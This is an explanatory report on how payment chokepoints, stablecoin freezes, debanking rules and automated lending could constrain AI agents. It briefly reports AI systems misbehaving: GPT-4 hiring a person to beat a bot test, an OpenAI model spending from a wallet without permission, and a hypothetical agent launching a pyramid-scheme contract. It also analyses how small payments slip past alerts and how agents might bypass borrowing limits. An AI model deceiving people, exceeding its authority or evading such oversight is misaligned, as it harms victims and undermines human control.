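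Tether froze $3.29 billion at 7,268 addresses from 2023 to 2025, while Circle froze $109 million at 372, according to AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*. Both companies acted much faster after thieves stole about $6.43 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026. *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Circle froze $823 million and Tether more than $1.5 billion. Circle's total was over seven times what it had frozen from 2023 to 2025.

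The analysis firm Elliptic estimated that the issuers and the security council of the Arbitrum blockchain froze or seized about 44% of the stolen money, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026), an AI-generated article with a human editor. About $3.6 billion remained out of their reach, even though the theft was highly conspicuous. The freezes also hit wallets that the thieves did not own (Daodu, 2026, *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*), so an agent that accepts stolen tokens from a customer could lose them despite doing nothing wrong.

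Circle has particular power over agents because 99.6% of the money that Hodge traced through x402 was in USDC. But somebody has to notice an agent before Circle can freeze its tokens. Hodge warns that agents' payments are too small to trigger most alerts based on value, and so numerous that they overwhelm alerts based on the number of payments. An agent that spends five cents at a time on preparing a fraud will therefore probably go unnoticed, although one that steals $10 million is likely to attract attention.

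The GENIUS Act, which the US Congress passed in July 2025, requires licensed issuers to be able to block transactions that break the law and to obey lawful orders to freeze or destroy particular tokens. Foreign issuers whose tokens trade on US platforms must be able to obey such orders too. The Act also places issuers under anti-money-laundering law, so they must watch for suspicious transactions, comply with sanctions and identify their account holders. It takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

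An issuer's account holders are mainly firms that buy tokens directly from it or redeem them for dollars. An agent that receives USDC from a customer normally isn't one of them, so the issuer doesn't have to find out who is behind the agent. The Act should make it easier to stop an agent that the authorities have already found, but it doesn't require an identity check for every wallet.

### Exchanges and sellers

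An agent that needs ordinary dollars usually has to use an exchange, which swaps tokens for money in a bank account. Governments have concentrated their identity checks at these exchanges. Marino and Juels note that some exchanges enforce the checks poorly, and that agents will need exchanges less as more sellers accept stablecoins directly.

Many sellers have their own reasons to want a known customer. The kitchen shop's landlord wants a tenant who can sign a lease and whom a court can order to pay. A wholesaler that delivers before payment wants a company it can bill, and an employee needs an employer who reports wages to the tax office. An agent could have enough USDC to pay all three and still be unable to deal with them. Online labour platforms are a partial exception, because the platform has to know who is paying but the worker may never learn who the client is. In 2023, as Denton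 recounts, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a person through Taskrabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots.

Computing power falls in between. Large cloud companies generally want a card and a customer's name, and governments could require them to check more carefully. Some smaller hosts accept cryptocurrency and ask for little more than an email address.

### What it costs to keep an agent running

A modest agent might need about $350 a month. FintecDaily gives illustrative prices of two cents for one answer from an AI model and eight cents for a piece of generated code. The other figures in the table are assumptions.

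| Item | Assumed use | Cost per month | Can the agent pay in stablecoins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 500 answers a day at $0.02 | $300 | Yes, from sellers that accept x402 |
| Data and searches | 100 requests a day at $0.01 | $30 | Yes, though many listed services don't work |
| Small rented server | One server, running all month | $20 | Yes, from some hosts |

If the agent mainly wrote code, at eight cents a time, the total would be $1,250. Running its own model would cost even more, but the agent might do so if the model's developer could otherwise cut it off. A specialised processor at $2 an hour costs $1,440 a month, and a large model might need eight, or about $11,500 a month.

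An agent could in principle pay all its running costs with stablecoins, but it would have a poor choice of sellers. Ling and colleagues found that the 25,163 offers on Base in the main x402 catalogue led to only 811 payment addresses, 249 of which had ever earned $10 or more. Of the 910 websites behind the offers, only 474 responded with a working request for payment. A seller that resells access to a model also needs an account with the model's developer. The developer can close that account, and the agent would then have to find another seller.

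Few agents seem to cover their own costs like this. Jin and colleagues' figures average about $38 per buyer for the month, enough for roughly 60 model answers a day but no server. The $5,000 to $11,000 a month that Hodge attributes to all agents on x402 would keep only 14 to 31 of these modest agents running. Most agents probably depend on someone who pays for the model and the server by card or invoice and can stop paying.

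An agent also needs money for its wallet. Its owner or customers can provide it, and t54 offers agents credit. An agent could also steal money or defraud people, as the OpenAI model did on a small scale when it paid fees from a wallet it had no permission to use. It would then need no lender or investor, but issuers are most willing to freeze money obtained this way.

### Does cryptocurrency create new kinds of harm?

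Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency lets an agent get by without banks, and that this is only part of the problem. They are especially concerned about smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold tokens and pay them out according to fixed rules. In their main example, a person tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings in any way it likes, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract.

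They describe three new kinds of harm. The first, which they call autonomy, is that nobody may be able to stop the scheme or return the money. Most smart contracts cannot be changed once they are on the blockchain, so the scheme could keep taking money from victims after the agent has been shut down. The second, anonymity, makes it hard to trace the scheme to the agent, or even to tell whether a person or a program created it. The third, automaticity, means that a contract can be set up to pay anyone who completes a task, so the agent could recruit helpers who have no reason to trust it and don't know what it is.

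Marino and Juels discuss the objection that criminals already do all of this and agents would merely replace them. They answer that agents can operate in far greater numbers than people, and can cause harm through mistakes or through goals that nobody gave them.

Denton is less worried about agents that use cryptocurrency. Most meaningful economic activity, including procurement and hiring, still involves regulated finance, and agents need exchanges to get ordinary money. Denton also expects even decentralised networks to come to depend on a few large firms, which can then act as chokepoints.

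The evidence from x402 mostly supports the last prediction. Nearly all the money is in one company's stablecoin, and one facilitator handles 64% of payments on Base. The facilitator is the weaker chokepoint, because a seller can switch to another by changing one setting. Arbitrum's council moved stolen tokens without the thieves' key, so some blockchains are less independent of human control than Marino and Juels generally describe. They concede that such exceptions exist and would make the harms milder.

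Denton's point about procurement and hiring holds for an agent that runs a shop, which needs stock, premises and staff, but it is much weaker for an agent that needs only $350 worth of model use, data and server time. It also barely applies to the pyramid scheme. The victims already hold cryptocurrency, so the scheme could take their money without the agent using an exchange. Cutting the agent off from banks would not shut the contract down.

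Whether anyone could stop the scheme would depend largely on which token it collected. If it took USDC, the issuer, Circle, could freeze the contract's balance as soon as someone reported the scheme. If it took ether, the Ethereum blockchain's own currency, no issuer could freeze the balance. Ethereum has reversed transactions at least once, but its users are unlikely to agree to that for an ordinary fraud.

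## How well has cutting off payments worked against other activities?

Cutting off payments has worked best against businesses that relied on card payments from the public, and only when someone kept finding their new accounts. A campaign that began in late 2011 ended most card-funded online sales of counterfeit software. Online pharmacies faced less persistent pressure and mostly moved to other banks. Payment firms have also cut off customers that no court had found to have broken the law, and since 2025 the US government has tried to restrict that practice.

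### Why a few firms end up in the middle

Farrell and Newman explain why so many payments pass through so few institutions. When a bank joins a network, it gains most by linking to banks that already have many links, so the best-connected banks become even better connected. A payment service also becomes more useful as more people use it, because shops want to accept the card that most customers carry, and customers want the card that most shops accept. Once a network is established, a challenger must offer something better and persuade many users to switch at about the same time. Farrell and Newman's examples of the resulting hubs include Visa, Mastercard and SWIFT. Businesses built these hubs for efficiency and profit, and governments later found they could use them for control.

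A government with legal authority over a network hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut someone off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. The government also needs domestic institutions that let it give such orders. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States and its allies can do both in financial messaging, as long as they agree. On the internet, the United States can make companies hand over information but has no institutions for ordering them to cut off other countries.

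The theory is about governments coercing one another. It doesn't predict when a card company will act against a shop, which depends on the company's own rules and on who complains.

### Three banks behind most of the spam

In 2010 most spammers worked on commission. An affiliate programme ran the online shop, took the customer's payment and arranged delivery, and the spammer typically received 30% to 50% of each sale. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of this business that would be hardest to replace (*Click Trajectories*, 2011).

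From August to October 2010, researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam. Their software visited the sites and picked out those selling medicines, replica luxury goods and software, which belonged to 45 programmes. The researchers then attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards. For 76 of these, the card issuer's records showed the acquiring bank, which collects the money for the seller.

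Only 13 acquiring banks appeared. Three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, served the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam for these goods. (This is a share of spam, not of sales, and it assumes that each programme used the same bank for all its sites, as the test purchases suggested.)

Sellers could quickly replace almost everything except their bank accounts. A new domain name cost less than a dollar in bulk, and thousands of companies rented out servers. A new account with an acquiring bank took days or weeks, and the researchers found no intermediary that would provide one in under five days. The researchers kept buying for another four months, during which many programmes changed banks, but only one bank was new to the list.

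Levchenko and colleagues suggested that the American banks that issue customers' cards should refuse certain payments to the acquiring banks on such a list. A few test purchases could update the list faster than sellers could open accounts. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) agreed that the researchers had found an important bottleneck, but cautioned that spammers had recovered from major setbacks before and that much spam did not sell anything directly.

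### What happened when card networks acted

Card networks soon tried something similar, but targeted the acquiring banks. In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods and raised its fines. Brand owners, payment firms and the White House had also agreed on a faster way to handle complaints. Under this process, a brand owner bought a counterfeit from a site and reported it to the card network, which identified the site's acquiring bank and told it to act or face fines.

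In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) measured the results. Over two years they tried to place 676 orders with 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 that sold counterfeit software, and 429 succeeded. They also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. In nearly every case, the account named in the complaint disappeared within 30 days.

The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from a programme after one of its accounts fell out of use.

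| Accounts that fell out of use | Number | Next payment through the same bank | Next payment through a different bank | No further successful purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, no complaint | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Medicines, complaint | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, complaint | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints about medicines mostly led sellers to switch banks and did not make them more likely to stop. For software, the share of accounts with no further successful purchase doubled to 38%, but that was only six accounts. Some purchases may also have failed because sellers had started turning away buyers they suspected of working for brand owners.

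Better evidence that the software campaign worked comes from the sellers. In late November 2011, one programme told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Soon afterwards, a participant on a Russian-language forum reported that all the counterfeit software programmes had closed. That was a slight exaggeration, because two programmes kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products, and they continued to sell counterfeits of other brands.

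McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to persistence. A single software manufacturer targeted every programme and then each new account, until even banks that specialised in risky sellers had no reason to take them. The pharmacy business was larger and more profitable, and the complaints against it were less complete.

Losing a bank was expensive even for sellers who found another. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover disputed payments. With a 180-day hold, a seller taking $2 million a month could have $1.2 million held back at any one time. The seller could lose all of it if the bank closed the account after a complaint, even though the test purchase that led to the complaint might have cost only a few tens of dollars.

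The surviving sellers adapted, often at a cost to themselves:

- **Screening customers.** Some pharmacies telephoned first-time buyers or asked for a copy of a driving licence. After one programme introduced this, a spammer complained that only about 10% of orders were going through.
- **Avoiding brand names.** Some replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent, so that the brand owner would have no trademark to complain about.
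- **Disguising the business.** In 2010 close to 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct code for the type of goods. By the last two months of the study, nearly 70% carried a wrong one, such as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.
- **Changing the means of payment.** Some software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin, without success.

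Google (2015) later listed disrupting payments to illegal pharmacies and counterfeit software shops among its academic partners' successes. But McCoy and colleagues measured the sellers' access to payments, not how much spam people received.

### WikiLeaks, Pornhub and the game stores

Sellers of counterfeit software were breaking the law almost by definition, but payment firms have also cut off payments in much more disputed cases.

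In December 2010, days after WikiLeaks began to publish secret US diplomatic cables, PayPal, Mastercard and Visa stopped handling donations to it. No court had found that WikiLeaks had broken the law. In October 2011 WikiLeaks said it had lost 95% of its revenue, and it suspended publishing to raise money. It had already begun to accept Bitcoin. In April 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Visa's local partner to resume processing the donations. WikiLeaks survived, and in 2016 it published the Democratic Party's emails.

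Visa and Mastercard stopped payments on Pornhub in December 2020, after a *New York Times* column described videos of child abuse and rape on the site. Within days, Pornhub removed every video from unverified users, which was most of its library. The following year, Mastercard began requiring banks to make sure adult sites checked the age and identity of everyone shown. The free site stayed open because it made most of its money from advertising, but performers who had verified their identities and sold their own videos there lost the income they had earned from card payments.

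In July 2025 an Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, urged payment firms to stop serving stores that sold games depicting rape and incest. Steam, the largest store for PC games, removed hundreds of titles and banned content that might violate payment firms' rules. The smaller store itch.io hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, including games unrelated to the complaint. Mastercard denied demanding restrictions on any game. Steam's owner, Valve, replied that its payment intermediaries had cited Mastercard's rule against damaging its brand. A developer whose game disappeared could not easily find out who had made the decision or appeal against it.

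Pornhub and Steam changed their rules within days to keep or win back card payments. Pornhub is the strongest example for supporters of cutting off payments, because the pressure led it to remove a large amount of material that nobody had checked. But in all three cases the payment firms acted before any court had heard the other side, and at Pornhub and itch.io, people nobody had accused of anything lost income or customers.

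### Operation Choke Point

Governments can also cut customers off indirectly, by making banks wary of serving them. In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and payment processors that served businesses the department associated with fraud, especially online payday lenders. Its defenders said it pursued firms that knowingly let fraudsters take money from people's accounts. Critics said banks also dropped lawful lenders, gun sellers and others to avoid trouble. The department's ethics office found no misconduct by the lawyers involved, but banks can drop customers without being ordered to. If a payday lender brings in $5,000 a year in fees and answering one subpoena costs $100,000, the bank has good reason to close the account, and the lender gets no hearing. The department ended the programme in 2017.

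Disputes over closed accounts continued, and in August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on what critics call "debanking". *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025) describes Operation Choke Point as a systematic effort by regulators to push banks away from lawful industries the regulators disliked. It requires regulators to stop using "reputation risk", broadly the risk that a customer will bring a bank bad publicity, when this could lead to politically motivated refusals. Regulators must also look for banks whose policies call for such refusals, and fine or discipline those that have broken the law.

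Two of the main bank regulators turned the first instruction into a rule that took effect on 9 June 2026. They are the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. They argue in the Federal Register (2026) that considering reputation risk let examiners' personal views into supervision and did not help predict which banks would fail. Some commenters on the proposal objected that considering it had allowed regulators to act early against predatory practices. The agencies replied that the laws against those practices remain in force. The Federal Reserve (2026) proposed a similar rule in February, and so has the credit union regulator, according to Mondaq.

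On 14 October 2026 the OCC reported that the nine largest national banks all had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that may have led them to refuse or limit services because of customers' beliefs or lawful business. *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026) cites restrictions on oil exploration, coal and firearms as examples. Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, called this "irrefutable evidence" that the banks had discriminated, a stronger claim than the finding that their policies may have had that effect. Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was also taking action against the nine banks.

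### Could a bank still refuse customers who use AI agents?

These rules would probably not stop a bank from refusing a customer for using an AI agent, unless the bank's reasons were political. The executive order covers refusals based on a customer's political or religious beliefs, or on lawful business that the bank "disagrees with or disfavors for political reasons".

Suppose a bank closes the kitchen shop's account after learning that an agent runs the shop. If the agent's payments had repeatedly set off fraud alerts, the bank has judged this customer on its own risk, as the order calls for. If the bank refuses every agent-run company because it can't tell good agents from bad ones, it isn't judging customers individually, which fits poorly with the order's stated policy. But the refusal isn't political, so it probably falls outside the definition. The shop would have the best case if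 the bank's managers rejected companies that use AI because they opposed AI on political grounds. Even then, the owner couldn't sue under the order, which states that it creates no right enforceable in court.

The OCC and FDIC rule helps the owner even less, because it restricts only the two agencies and leaves banks free to choose their customers. An examiner may no longer tell a bank to drop agent-run shops because they might embarrass it. The examiner may still criticise weak controls against hacking, fraud or money laundering, as long as this is not a pretext. A bank criticised this way might decide that refusing all agents is cheaper than improving its controls.

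The October ban on outside agents at JPMorganChase, Citigroup and Bank of America differs from the refusals in the OCC's report, although all three companies own banks named in it. Customers kept their accounts and could still make payments themselves, whatever their politics. The OCC has said it will consider further changes to its rules. If it required banks to assess every customer individually, a ban on all agents would be harder to defend.

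The new rules remove one way public disapproval might have restrained agents. If an agent-run company did something lawful but widely hated, regulators could once have warned its bank that keeping the company as a customer might damage the bank's reputation. Two of those regulators can no longer do so, although the bank may still drop the company on its own initiative.

### What carries over to AI agents

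An agent-run company that sells to the public is in much the same position as the spam sellers. If the kitchen shop's agent started selling counterfeit knives, the brand owner could buy one, report it and have the shop's account closed without knowing an agent was involved. The agent might set up a new website in minutes, but the company would still need another acquiring bank.

The comparison is much weaker for an agent that only spends money. Few banks will collect payments for risky sellers, but thousands issue cards, and $20 for a rented server looks like an ordinary purchase. Farrell and Newman note that their theory does not apply to goods that many suppliers sell without needing a shared network. An agent that only spends may also be able to pay in stablecoins. Bitcoin did not work for the counterfeit software sellers, partly because most of their customers were used to paying by card.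 An agent buying what it needs does not have to persuade customers to change how they pay, and it may need only a few sellers who accept stablecoins.

Agents are also easier to replace than bank accounts. If a card network blocks one agent, its owner can start another copy of the same model with the same instructions. Blocking a single agent may therefore achieve about as little as taking down one of a spammer's domain names. Acting against the owner would be more effective because the owner can't quickly get a new legal identity, though one with several companies can switch to another.

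However, acting against the principal can hurt many more people. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents for its customers and one agent commits fraud. Closing the company's account would stop the fraud, but it would also stop the other 9,999 agents, most of which might be booking travel or paying invoices. A bank would hesitate to close such a large company's account. It would much more readily close the account of a small business with one agent, even if that agent had done less harm.

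The software campaign also had advantages that would be hard to reproduce. The manufacturer knew which products were its own, had a financial reason to keep complaining and could prove each case with a cheap purchase. Anyone who wants new powers to cut off agents would have to find people with similar knowledge and motivation. Test purchases might reveal some misconduct. For example, a tester could return a chopping board to the kitchen shop and see whether the agent paid the promised refund. But a purchase would not show whether the agent had lied to its suppliers.

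## What is lost when software decides who gets credit?

When software alone decides on a loan, no one can refuse it for a reason the software's designers didn't think of. Removing human judgment often costs lenders little, because staff in several experiments used much of their discretion to win business. But those experiments measured profits and missed payments, not harm to anyone outside the loan. Several firms have begun to offer small loans to AI agents, sometimes without human approval.

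### How an automated credit decision works

Suppose the kitchen shop applies for its $20,000 stock loan to a lender that uses algorithmic financing, in which a model or program grants credit without a person deciding each case. The software gathers data such as the shop's sales, bank balance, debts and past repayments. A statistical model that the lender trained on many earlier loans then estimates the chance that the shop will repay. The software rejects applicants who fall below the lender's cut-off. It gives the rest a borrowing limit and an interest rate, usually with lower limits and higher rates for riskier borrowers.

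Suppose the model puts the shop's chance of repaying the $20,000 loan at 98%. The lender charges 8% for one year, pays 4% for the money it lends, and would recover nothing after a default. It gets back $21,600 if the shop repays, or $21,168 on average given the 2% chance of default. The money costs the lender $20,800, so the expected surplus is $368 and the software approves the loan. At 8% interest, the lender breaks even if the chance of repayment is about 96.3%, so it would not set its cut-off any lower.

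Suppose the shop's agent will sell some of its chopping boards with false claims about food safety, causing customers an expected $1,000 of harm. That is nearly three times the lender's surplus, but the software counts it only if it makes repayment less likely. If lawsuits cut the chance of repayment to 96%, the lender would expect to lose $64, and the software would refuse the loan.

A lender could add the $1,000 to its costs, but someone would first have to estimate it. The lender records which borrowers miss payments, so a model can learn to predict missed payments. But the lender has no record of which borrowers misled their customers, so the model has no examples of that to learn from.

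A loan officer who did the same sums as the software would also approve the loan, but the officer could ignore the sums, for good or bad reasons.

### Car loans with and without people

In 2013, one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States introduced a program to underwrite loans, which means deciding whether to lend and on what terms. It kept its human underwriters and randomly assigned each application, with equal probability, to a person or the program, which allowed a direct comparison between them. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) analysed about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships, which led to 140,000 loans.

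The program's loans were 10.2% more profitable than loans that people had approved, and their default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower than the roughly 23.5% for those loans. Their interest rates were also 0.44 points higher, so part of the extra profit probably came from charging borrowers more. According to the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on riskier and more complicated ones.

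Human underwriters did particularly badly where they had a reason to bend the rules. Lenders bid against one another for these loans, and this lender had stricter rules for loans above 125% of the car's value. The underwriters favoured risky borrowers just below that threshold and offered them lower rates, which made the bids more likely to win. After three years, the program's loans just below the threshold had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans.

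So the underwriters were weighing their chance of winning the deal as well as the chance of repayment. Car loans rarely raise the question of harm to outsiders, so this experiment can't show whether an underwriter would have refused a loan on those grounds. It does show that people who want to close deals may let that goal influence how they use their discretion.

### What people do when they can overrule the software

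Many lenders let software recommend and a person decide. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested this arrangement with trade credit, in which suppliers let business customers pay later. The 428 suppliers in the experiment used a platform whose model scored customers from 0 to 100 and recommended a credit line for each. At the end of November 2018, half of the suppliers, chosen at random, got an on-screen slider for raising or lowering the recommended amount.

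The suppliers with the slider departed from the model's recommendations by 18% more than the others. Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more among their customers. The improvement came only from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little data. Payment got worse among customers that several suppliers were competing for, but the suppliers with the slider also saw a 68% larger increase in orders. Costello and colleagues suggest that people may have been balancing credit risk against future sales, whereas a model usually learns to predict a single outcome.

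A newly formed company run by an agent has almost no history, so it resembles the customers for whom human judgement helped. The advantage of human judgement might not last long, because an agent's sales and payments quickly produce data that software can read.

Every supplier on the platform saw the same score for a given customer, while the suppliers' own adjustments varied widely. If lenders share a score, a borrower rejected by one will probably be rejected by the rest. An agent would find that harder to get around than a refusal from one cautious loan officer among many. Sharing a score would also spread mistakes, since a reckless agent with a mistakenly good score could borrow from every lender.

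Loan officers made the decisions at a small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province from 2016 to 2020, and software made them alone from 2021. In mid-2023 the company brought people back to work alongside the software because it wanted to grow, not for safety. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the lender could no longer charge risky applicants enough and its software was rejecting too many of them.

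*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied the loans this company approved in 2024. The software analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends a decision. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final choice. The software had recommended refusing 61% of the approved loans. On average, the officers' changes reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, although they increased it in 52% of cases.

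The officers did best when they used information that is hard to put in a database, such as a borrower's explanation of a lawsuit or whether relatives would help with repayment. They did worse when they had personal connections to the applicant, late on Fridays when they might still have weekly targets to meet, and in the half hour before dinner. Personal connections did less damage after July 2024, when the company began to judge officers explicitly on how many of their loans defaulted.

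Encouraging staff to question the software may also help. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made fairer and more accurate decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically.

### Would a person have counted the harm?

A person would sometimes have counted the $1,000, but these studies give little reason to think so would most people. The officers in Zhejiang overruled the software mainly to lend more, and the suppliers made their largest adjustments upwards. Their employers' rewards partly determined what they considered, and few employers reward an officer for turning away a customer who would have repaid.

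The half-hour conversation is probably the most valuable thing that full automation removes. An officer who asked the kitchen shop's owner about complaints might learn that the agent writes the safety claims and that nobody has checked them. The officer might then refuse a loan that looked profitable, out of conscience or fear of newspaper coverage. A program that receives only sales and payment data can't come across this information by accident.

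People also tend to react strongly to striking facts. Earlier research by Liu, summarised by Chen and colleagues, found that loan officers used fewer pieces of financial information than a machine-learning model and gave more weight to the most noticeable ones. This makes them worse at predicting repayment, but it might also make them more likely to stop at an alarming detail, such as a report that the shop's boards had made someone ill.

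### MYbank's loans to millions of small businesses

Many small loans never had a loan officer for software to replace. MYbank, which the Chinese payments company Ant Group set up in 2015, lends to small businesses without collateral. It calls its method "310" because applying takes less than three minutes, approval takes less than one second, and no person intervenes. The software uses more than 3,000 variables. According to IFC (2020), it relies mainly on sales and payment data from Ant and its affiliate Alibaba, because many borrowers have no credit history or collateral.

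By mid-2019, MYbank had lent 2 trillion yuan (about $290 billion) to nearly 16 million small companies, according to Fortune (2019). Singapore Management University puts the number of borrowers at 35 million in 2020 and says the bank's approval rate quickly rose to four times that of traditional lenders, which typically rejected 80% of small companies' loan requests. The Asian Banker's *The adoption of AI in banking is irreversible* reports that more than 50 million business owners had used MYbank's credit by the end of 2022, and that about 80% of them had previously been unable to get a loan.

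Half-hour interviews with all 35 million borrowers would have taken loan officers 17.5 million hours, or a year's full-time work for almost 9,000 people. The bank's poorest customers borrow an average of about $635, so the interest would hardly cover the cost of the interview. Without the software, most of these borrowers would have received no loan.

MYbank remains large and profitable. It had assets of 483.6 billion yuan in mid-2025 and made a profit of 2.05 billion yuan in the first half of that year, according to *民营银行竞渡* (张 and 李, 2025). In its early years, only about 1% of its loans went bad. More recent figures cover China's private banks as a group, which MYbank and its rival WeBank dominate. The group's share of bad loans rose from 1.26% in 2021 to 1.68% in 2025, above the average for commercial banks, according to the rating agency Lianhe in *2026 年民营银行行业分析* (联合资信, 2026). Lianhe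 says these banks' small borrowers are especially sensitive to swings in the economy.

MYbank's record is good evidence that software can choose borrowers who repay, even among people other lenders ignored. It contains no information on whether those borrowers cheated their customers or underpaid their staff. People still decide how the software works, and the bank is responsible for the results. Since October 2025, Chinese rules have barred banks that lend through online partners from outsourcing their core responsibility for controlling risk.

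### AI models as loan officers and investors

The programs in these studies mostly predict repayment from numbers. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most agents, can also read a business plan or an applicant's explanation, so it could in principle ask some of a loan officer's questions. It can also introduce unintended prejudices. In 2024, researchers led by Donald Bowen of Lehigh University gave language models real mortgage applications and varied the applicant's stated race and credit score. Black applicants needed a credit score about 120 points higher than otherwise identical white applicants to get the same approval rate. Telling the models to use no bias removed most of the approval gap.

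That result supports both sides of the argument about software. The models treated race as relevant although nobody had told them to. Adding a single sentence then changed the decisions on every application, which would be much harder to do with a thousand loan officers. A lender might also instruct a model to consider harm to outsiders, but it would still need to test whether the instruction worked.

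Language models have also done well at choosing start-ups, at least in retrospect. In VCBench, a 2025 test, models predicted from 9,000 anonymised profiles which founders would succeed. The most precise model's picks succeeded more than six times as often as start-ups in general, compared with about three times for leading venture capital firms. The comparison favours the models, because the investors had to choose before anyone knew the outcome and then persuade the founders to take their money. The test also defined success in financial terms, so a founder who grew rich by deceiving customers would count as a good pick.

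In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) expects AI agents in finance to work mainly under human supervision in the near term. The AI chief executive in Anthropic's shop experiment readily approved requests for leniency, which is some reason to want that supervision.

### Loans to AI agents

A few firms now offer credit to agents themselves, usually in stablecoins. In May 2026 Bank of Bots announced what it called the world's first loan to an AI agent. The agent's human operator first passed a KYC identity check, according to FF News' *Bank of Bots Emerges from Stealth to Launch the First Financial Infrastructure* (2026). The agent then applied, signed the agreement with its own cryptographic key and received USDC in a wallet it controlled, with no person involved at that point.

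Bank of Bots based the decision partly on the agent's payment record. Its score for agents reflects how much they have paid, how many different parties they have dealt with, how old their accounts are and whether they have repaid earlier loans. Neither FF News nor The Paypers states the size of the loan, the interest rate or whether the operator has to pay if the agent doesn't. Both describe repayment as still to come.

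ClawCredit, from the payments start-up t54, examines the agent more closely. It pays sellers on the agent's behalf through x402 and collects the money later. t54's user instructions, *Claw Credit*, require an invitation code and the part of the agent's program that makes its main decisions. The software also collects the agent's prompts and records of its reasoning. ClawCredit assesses each purchase separately and may raise the agent's credit limit as it uses and repays credit. For now, a person must make repayments through a website. The instructions use a $5 purchase as an example but give no typical limits or default rates.

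Clawloan advertises "Zero Human Approval" and asks for no collateral. Its *Agent Documentation* lists loans of $10 to $50 for new agents, $100 to $500 for those with at least five repaid loans, and $1,000 or more for verified agents. An agent's owner can set a lower limit. Loans last up to seven days and cost 2% to 8% a year. A $50 loan for a week at 8% a year earns about 8 cents in interest, so one default would wipe out the interest on about 650 such loans. Lenders also receive 5% of any profit the agent reports. The documentation gives no figures for how much Clawloan has lent or how many borrowers have defaulted.

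Aave, a long-established lending program on several blockchains, normally requires a borrower to deposit tokens worth more than the loan, but it also allows a depositor to let someone else borrow against that deposit. ustack's *Agent Credit* describes a set of scripts that use this feature to give an agent credit. The agent's owner chooses which tokens it can borrow and how much of each, and can cancel the permission at any time. If the agent doesn't repay, the owner loses collateral.

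The scripts also cap each transaction and refuse to borrow if the owner's deposit would become too small relative to the debt. At the default setting, the deposit could lose a third of its value before Aave started selling it. Both limits are settings in a file that the scripts read, so an agent that used its own key to send instructions directly to Aave could probably bypass them. The maximum that the owner has approved for each token is safer to rely on because Aave itself enforces it.

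The table shows what each arrangement takes into account before an agent can borrow.

| Arrangement | Identity | Purpose | Conduct | Repayment | Who loses if the agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of Bots | The operator passes KYC; the agent has its own key | Not mentioned | Volume and variety of past payments | Past loans | Bank of Bots or its funders, unless the operator must pay |
| ClawCredit | An invitation code and a registered name | The reasoning behind each purchase | Code, prompts and records of reasoning | Past repayments; a person pays the bill | t54, unless that person pays |
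| Clawloan | A registered name and the operator's wallet address | Not considered | Not considered | Number of loans repaid | Whoever supplied the USDC |
| Aave delegation | A wallet that the depositor has approved | Not considered | Not considered | Value of the deposit | The depositor |

ClawCredit comes closest to examining an agent's conduct, but it does so to judge whether t54 will be repaid. Under Aave's approach, the lender doesn't need to examine the agent, because the depositor bears the loss. The depositor therefore has the strongest reason to watch the agent, much like an owner who guarantees a bank loan.

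None of these services publishes enough to show that agents borrow regularly or repay reliably. Bank of Bots has announced one loan, and the behavior of Aave's many ordinary borrowers isn't evidence of how agents would behave. Several other lenders for agents, including Clawrence, RSoft Agentic Bank and Fibor, exist only on test networks, where tokens have no monetary value. Fibor's developers have already built a way for an agent's human guardian to hand over control permanently, according to Product Hunt.

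Some developers want to keep a person in the decision. Chainlink's *Agent Treasury* describes a hackathon project in which an agent proposes how much to borrow and whom to pay, and its owner approves the plan before any money moves. The owner could then ask what the loan is for, though someone would again have to review each request.

### How an agent could manufacture a good record

A lender that relies on an agent's record has to trust that the record reflects real business. An owner could build a long history with many apparent trading partners by having several linked wallets pay one another. Ling and colleagues found this pattern in most x402 payments. Bank of Bots bases its score on logged transactions and proofs of payment. A proof can show that money moved, but not that the recipient was independent or provided anything in return.

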